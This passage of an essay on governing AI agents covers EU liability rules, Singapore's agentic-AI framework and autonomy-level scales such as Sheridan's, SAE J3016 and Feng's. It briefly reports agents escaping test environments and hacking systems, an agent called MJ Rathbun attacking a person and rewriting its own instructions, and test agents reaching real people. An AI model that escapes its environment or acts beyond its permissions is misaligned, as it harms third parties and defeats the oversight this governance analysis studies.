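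The AI Act does not compensate victims either. A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defects, even without proof that they were careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The harm covered includes injury, damaged property and some lost data, but a person who suffers only damage to their reputation would have to rely on national defamation law.

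### Agents that left their test environments

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind most software agents. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

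Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The purpose is reasonable, since a laboratory needs to be able to find dangerous behaviour before customers do.

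The exclusion doesn't protect testing in real-world conditions, though the companies could reply that the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory and that they had planned a closed test. The exclusion would also be a weaker defence for a model already on sale when the test took place. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use.

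The Commission seems to have the better argument for any model already on the market. The companies' position is stronger for an unreleased model, although it would oddly give a company fewer duties under the Act while it knew least about what its model could do. The owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whether or not the model has been released.

### Singapore's framework for agents

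Singapore's government announced guidance specifically for AI agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which developed the framework, issued a revised version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

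Singapore's framework for agentic AI applies to any organisation that deploys agents there, whether it builds or buys them. It therefore covers the ordinary coding or purchasing agent that the EU's high-risk rules mostly leave out, though without the EU's penalties. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

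Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts. Under three of them, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, and add technical controls. Limiting risks includes restricting the tools and data that each agent can reach. To make people accountable, organisations should settle who is responsible for what and choose the points at which a person must approve an action, such as an irreversible payment. The technical controls include tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

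The last part, "enabling end-user responsibility", gives most of the duties to the organisation. Customers who deal with an agent need to know what it can do and how to reach a person. Employees who use agents in their own work need training and need to keep the basic skills that the agent might otherwise replace. Bainbridge made the same recommendation for plant operators in 1983. End users are then expected to use the agent properly, which is fair only if they have had the information and training.

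An organisation that ignored the framework wouldn't face a penalty for that alone. But if its agent sent a customer's savings to the wrong account without anyone's approval, the customer's lawyer could cite the recommended approval points as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done.

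## What levels-of-autonomy scales say about the person

Laws assign duties to people and companies, such as the deployer in the EU's AI Act. Engineers more often describe an automated system by its level of autonomy, a rank on a scale of how a person and a machine divide the work. These ranks have also begun to guide the governance of AI agents. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) calls for stricter controls on agents at higher levels. A rank shows roughly what work remains for the person, but rarely who that person is or what they owe to anyone the system harms.

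### Ten levels for undersea machines

The best-known early scale comes from research on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person could use a distant arm or camera with a computer's help. Its ten levels run from a computer that only carries out orders to one that decides whether to do the job at all.

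| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job once the person hands it over | Works out everything first |
| 2 | Lists the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | Can ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and does it if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives plenty of warning | Can stop it |
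| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | May learn what happened |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and whether to report | Has no guaranteed part |

Suppose the arm has to take a nut off a bolt. At Level 3 the computer suggests a grip and the person can choose another. At Level 5 it waits for the person to approve before acting. At Level 6 it announces that it will start turning in a minute unless the person objects. At Level 8 it reports whether the nut came off only if the person asks.

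Up to Level 6, the scale ranks how much control the person has over the next action, and from Level 7 it ranks how much the person learns afterwards. A coding agent's approval prompt is a clear example of Level 5. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, was somewhere between Levels 7 and 9, depending on how reliably it reported to the person who ran it. That person could also switch the agent off, a power that the upper levels don't cover. The scale also depends on someone being available to respond, since a warning at Level 6 is useless to a person who is asleep.

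Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single rank with four, one for each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge the result first by its effects on people, such as their workload and awareness of the situation, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of mistakes.

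This version describes the Austin school bus incident much better. The Waymo car automated the image gathering, the decision to set off and the driving. It requested one piece of analysis from a remote assistant, whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. A single rank for the whole system would make the assistant look almost irrelevant, because the car did nearly everything. Ranking each of the four stages separately shows the person's small contribution at the stage where the mistake happened.

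Rating the four stages separately for emergencies would also have shown a weakness in Uber's test car. In normal driving the software handled all four stages. In an emergency it still gathered and analysed the information, but for one second it left the choice and the braking to the safety driver, without alerting them.

### The same car at Level 3 or Level 4

SAE's J3016 standard for road vehicles defines each level partly by the human's role. Barbara Wendling, the committee's chair, gave SAE International the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is Level 3 if a remote person steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person only sends instructions. The same car in the same situation can be at either level, depending on what the company relies on the person to do.

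The boundary is less sharp than the example suggests. As a last resort, Tesla lets its staff remotely drive a badly placed car at up to 10 mph, which seems to make the car Level 3 by Wendling's reasoning. Tesla could reply that the car had already stopped safely, as Level 4 requires, and that driving it away is more like towing. Bogdoll and colleagues say that a Level 4 car drops to Level 1 or 2 while a person drives it remotely. They rate what the system is doing at the time, whereas Wendling rates what the company designed it to do.

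J3016 supports Wendling's approach. Canellas and Haga (2020) point out in *Unsafe At Any Level* that the standard's levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's intention. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber was developing a car to run without a driver, so its software was probably Level 4 by intention. But the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road constantly and take over without warning, as a Level 2 driver must. Someone who knew only the intended level would have thought that nobody needed to watch.

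A person's role can also change during one trip. Wendling describes a car with a Level 3 feature for motorways. Its owner drives to the motorway, becomes a fallback-ready user there, and is the driver again at the exit. If the car also has a Level 4 valet feature, the owner can get out and let it park itself. It is therefore more accurate to give a level to a feature than to a car.

J3016 isn't meant to settle liability. It "is not a specification and imposes no requirements", in the words Canellas and Haga quote, and Wendling calls it "a convention" that could have been different. But a level can matter in court. Wendling warned that a company risks serious liability if it promises a Level 3 feature and sells one that needs the driver's constant attention. Lawmakers also use the levels, as Texas did when it made the owner or authorisation holder answer for citations at Levels 4 and 5. However,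 a level doesn't determine anyone's share of the blame. George McGee was the driver of a Level 2 car in Florida, and the jury still put a third of the fault on Tesla.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed a software agent "to operate without user involvement". It names each level on its scale after the role that remains for the user.

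| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | User's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User plans and makes the decisions; agent helps on request | Full control of the work; agent acts only when the user asks or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, sometimes in parallel | Edit the plan and the results; take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Pause, comment and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
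| 4 | Approver | Agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Choose in advance what needs approval; approve, refuse or supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | Agent does everything | Read the activity log; use an emergency off-switch |

The scale's example uses one agent and one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same throughout.

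As an operator, the user chooses what to read and which data to download, while the agent suggests searches and completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, leaves the summarising to the agent and does the data analysis. When the agent reaches a paywall, the user decides whether the article is worth getting.

A consultant reviews the plan too, but has to ask the agent to change it. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any statistical work begins, so the agent rewrites its plan. An approver sees the plan only for information. The agent asks for a login or access key when it needs one. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a bulleted format, whereas a Level 3 agent would have asked what kind of report the user wanted. An observer just receives the finished report.

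The example supports the main argument of Feng and colleagues, that autonomy is a design choice and doesn't follow from capability. Developers can make a capable agent stop and ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple jobs. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools, so an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

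Separating autonomy from capability is a useful correction to the idea that better models must have less supervision. In Claude Code, for example, the same model can ask about every command or run overnight in auto mode. But the two aren't completely separate, because a Level 4 agent must be capable of reliably recognising which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the danger that approvers stop reading what they approve.

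The scale also assumes that the developer sets the level, but the user often does. Claude Code users who turn off permission checks raise the agent's level without anyone redesigning the agent.

The user may also not be human, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI agent. A subagent that obeys another agent's every instruction could therefore count as Level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, even if no person is watching either agent. An auditor would have to trace the requests back to a person to learn anything about human supervision.

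### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. An independent body would test the agent privately, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it, with a quicker procedure for small updates.

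Developers and auditors could use the certificates to decide what to test. They might focus on long-term planning for a Level 4 or 5 agent, and on whether the agent asks for help at the right moments for Level 2 or 3. The certificates could also help people combine agents. A group of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it.

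In the proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, the agent attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is Level 5. If it falls short, a user becomes more involved in each round, first giving approvals and refusals, then advice, until the agent passes. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice would be Level 3.

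This procedure could give a careless agent a reassuring result. An agent that never asks for permission and gets half its tasks wrong would fail alone and pass only with a great deal of help, so the examiner might put it at Level 2. The agent would still act without asking, and often be wrong, if a company then ran it unattended. A safer test would also record what the agent does when it needs help and nobody answers.

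The person who ran MJ Rathbun would have had trouble keeping a certificate valid, because each switch to another company's model and each edit the agent made to its personality file could have called for a renewal. That might be a good reason to refuse a certificate to an agent that can rewrite its own instructions. But a hobbyist would have had no reason to apply for one unless GitHub or a law required it.

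Feng and colleagues suggest the UK AI Security Institute as a possible issuer. The institute has the expertise, but agents in its own hacking test in July 2026 reached real people, which shows how hard it is to describe an agent's environment correctly.

### Other scales for AI agents

Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offered a different scale as a draft for discussion. His *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) ranks agents mainly by what a person has to approve, and suggests who in a company should authorise each level.

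| Level | The human's part | Who might authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performs every action, with advice from the AI | Not specified |
| 1 | Approves each action | Business owner |
| 2 | Approves a plan or a batch of actions | Manager and security team |
| 3 | Sets boundaries and handles cases outside them | Formal review board |
| 4 | Watches for anomalies and intervenes | Executives, who accept the risk in writing |
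| 5 | Gives only strategic oversight | Nobody, since Reavis thinks no company should use it yet |

Reavis's scale covers accountability in more detail than Feng's, because someone in a specified job has to approve each increase in autonomy. For example, Garner Health made auto mode the default for its employees. Auto mode is roughly Level 3, so under Reavis's proposal a review board would have considered that decision.

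Reavis also insists that software must enforce the boundaries, whereas no software enforced Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit. Reavis recognises that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, since a Level 3 agent that moves money is more dangerous than one that makes easily reversible changes. His estimate that most organisations have no formal way to classify their agents is only a rough guess, because it rests on conversations and unnamed surveys.

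The proposal works less well outside a company. The person who ran MJ Rathbun had no security team or executives and would have authorised themselves.

Role names also change meaning from one scale to another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's levels with a 2023 scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In Morris's scale, the "consultant" is the AI, which helps when a person calls on it, while in Feng's it is the person, whom the agent asks for advice. So an employee told that an agent is "at consultant level" can't tell who is supposed to be in charge.

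*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) stays closer to the SAE levels. Its Level 3 agent has full autonomy in some conditions and decides when to transfer control back to a human. SAE's Level 3 has a similar handover, but it also names the fallback-ready user who has to take over. Without such a person, an agent can hand over control when no one is there to take it.

### Five people on the scales

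One objection to level scales is that they describe "who does what", when designers need to know "who can do what". Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, attributes this point to the researcher Neelam Naikar. The distinction matters here because several people in these cases could have done far more than they did. The table places each person on Feng's scale twice, and the placements are approximate.

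| Person | Role by what they could do | Role by what they did | Duty that the role leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe safety driver | Collaborator | Not even an observer just before the crash | Watch the road throughout |
| Waymo assistant in the Austin case | Consultant | Consultant, for a few seconds | Answer with care |
| Flight coordinator, proposed Part 108 | Consultant | Usually an observer | Intervene in time |
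| Coding-agent user in auto mode | Collaborator | Approver if awake, observer at most if asleep | Check the work and limit the agent's access |
| Person who ran MJ Rathbun | Collaborator | Mostly an observer | Stop the agent and repair the harm |

No role on Feng's scale combines constant attention with immediate control, as Vasquez's job as a safety driver did. She could take the wheel at any moment, as a collaborator can. Her job of watching sounds more like an observer's, but Feng's observer may look at a log whenever they like, while a safety driver who looks away for five seconds can miss a pedestrian.

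The Waymo assistant fits the role of consultant fairly well, because the car took the lead and requested a judgement. But by Feng's definition the assistant isn't the user, because the user is whoever made the initial request, which in a robotaxi is usually a passenger or a dispatcher. The scale only has room for one person, while a robotaxi service involves several with different powers. J3016 handles this better because it names the remote assistant separately.

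A flight coordinator could change a drone's heading but couldn't fly it with a joystick, so the control was indirect, like a consultant's. With 20 drones in the air, the coordinator would be an observer of most of them and might be giving commands to one. A scale that ranks each drone separately would rate all 20 flights as well supervised, because it doesn't count how many drones share a supervisor.

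Kai Zhou's night with a coding agent shows how much one person's role can change within a single task. He was a collaborator while he set up the work. In auto mode he became an approver, whom the software would prompt if the classifier blocked too many actions. Once asleep, he could neither approve nor observe anything, and in the morning he reviewed the pull requests as a collaborator again. The agent and its settings could stay the same from bedtime until 5 a.m., so the change in supervision came entirely from Zhou.

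A user who approves every command is also hard to place. Feng calls the Level 4 user an "approver", but that user hears only about obstacles and consequential actions. An agent that must ask before each step has low autonomy by Feng's definition, and it is Level 1 on Reavis's scale and Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's. A company that writes "Level 5" in a policy therefore needs to say which scale it means, because Level 5 on Feng's scale is an agent that never asks.

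The person who ran MJ Rathbun could rewrite its instructions or take over its accounts, but mostly read its blog and told it not to ask questions. Reporters called this person the agent's operator, meaning whoever had set it up and kept it running. Feng and colleagues use "operator" for the most active kind of user, who plans the work and stays in charge throughout. The word could also refer to OpenAI's former browser-using agent, Operator, which they classify as Level 2.

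The off-switch matters most in this case. Feng and colleagues give one to even the most passive user, the observer, but the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* says that an observer can only monitor. A company that followed the summary might not build a switch. The scale also doesn't oblige the user to stop the agent, and a switch alone wouldn't have helped Shambaugh. The person who ran MJ Rathbun already had one and left the agent on for six days after the article appeared.

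### The case against levels

Some critics would abandon levels altogether. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by an advisory committee to the Pentagon, reviewed many military studies of autonomy levels and called them "counter-productive", mainly because they focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with people. The board also said a system can have different levels for different functions at the same time. A surveillance drone might be highly autonomous at navigation, following its route unaided, while a person still has to identify every vehicle it films.

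The board instead wanted designers to consider the people at each rank, from the operator who controls a vehicle and its sensors, through the team leader who replans the mission, to the commander. It also wanted them to ask how the division of work changes between phases of a mission, and to make trade-offs explicit, such as the one between a plan's efficiency and how easily it can be revised when something unexpected happens.

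Looking at each rank is especially helpful for finding the operator. In Austin, the assistant answered one question, while more senior people at Waymo decided whether to run cars during school bus hours. A single autonomy level for the car leaves out the second group. But describing a system from three views takes pages, and a police officer or an insurer may need a label that fits on a form.

In 2013, Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues listed the idea that autonomy levels are useful as one of "seven deadly myths" about autonomous systems. They argued that autonomy includes distinct qualities, such as self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (the freedom to act without outside control). A machine can have much of one and little of the other, so a single scale gives very different machines the same level. Feng partly answers this objection by separating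 capability from autonomy, but still uses one number for planning, acting and asking.

Canellas and Haga applied this criticism to cars. They compare a Level 2 driver to a member of a two-person team whose partner has all the instructions. The partner may stop at any time without notice, and if the work isn't finished, the other person takes all the blame. Like Bainbridge, they object to leaving people whatever tasks the engineers couldn't automate. They conclude that accidents at Level 2 are foreseeable and that carmakers shouldn't escape responsibility by blaming the driver.

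Their argument is stronger against Level 2 cars than against the idea of levels. Removing the Level 2 label wouldn't make a driver better at watching a reliable machine. The label may even help, because a court can see from it that the manufacturer knew it was relying on the driver's attention. Wendling defends the levels on the grounds that people couldn't argue about these questions without a shared vocabulary.

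### Repairing the scales

David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop levels of automation, opened a 2018 journal debate about them. He wanted more detailed levels that predict how people will respond, including how much they notice and how they cope when the automation fails. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he noted several conceptual criticisms, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes".

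Among those who replied, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence and said that such models had been little use for predicting performance in complex process control. According to Kaber's summary, Mary Cummings thought levels were good for classifying systems but not for designing them. Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected it to remain mostly a matter of experience and trial and error. Canellas and Haga report that he also wrote that he had never meant levels as a prescription for design. That weakens the criticism of his original scale, but not the criticism of later users who treated it as a plan.

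Mica Endsley and Christopher Wickens defended levels but asked for something broader. Endsley had experimental support from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which found that the chosen level changed both routine performance and recovery after a failure. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley keeps the level as one choice in a larger model of human oversight that also covers attention, engagement and trust. The model addresses what *From Here to Autonomy* calls the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it know less about what is happening and become less able to take over.

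The defenders have the better case on whether levels matter for predicting performance, although the evidence is weaker for professional crews. But none of the replies that Kaber summarises deals with the complaint about responsibility, which matters most for deciding who the operator is.

Adding a few facts about the person to each level could address part of that complaint. A company might describe an agent as "Feng Level 4, one named engineer on call, reply within ten minutes, agent pauses if nobody replies". The description would still fit on a form, and an auditor could test it by sending a request at 3 a.m. Zhou's overnight run would need a longer reply time, which seems acceptable for experiments that can wait until morning. The person who ran MJ Rathbun would have had to write that nobody would reply and that the agent would keep publishing.
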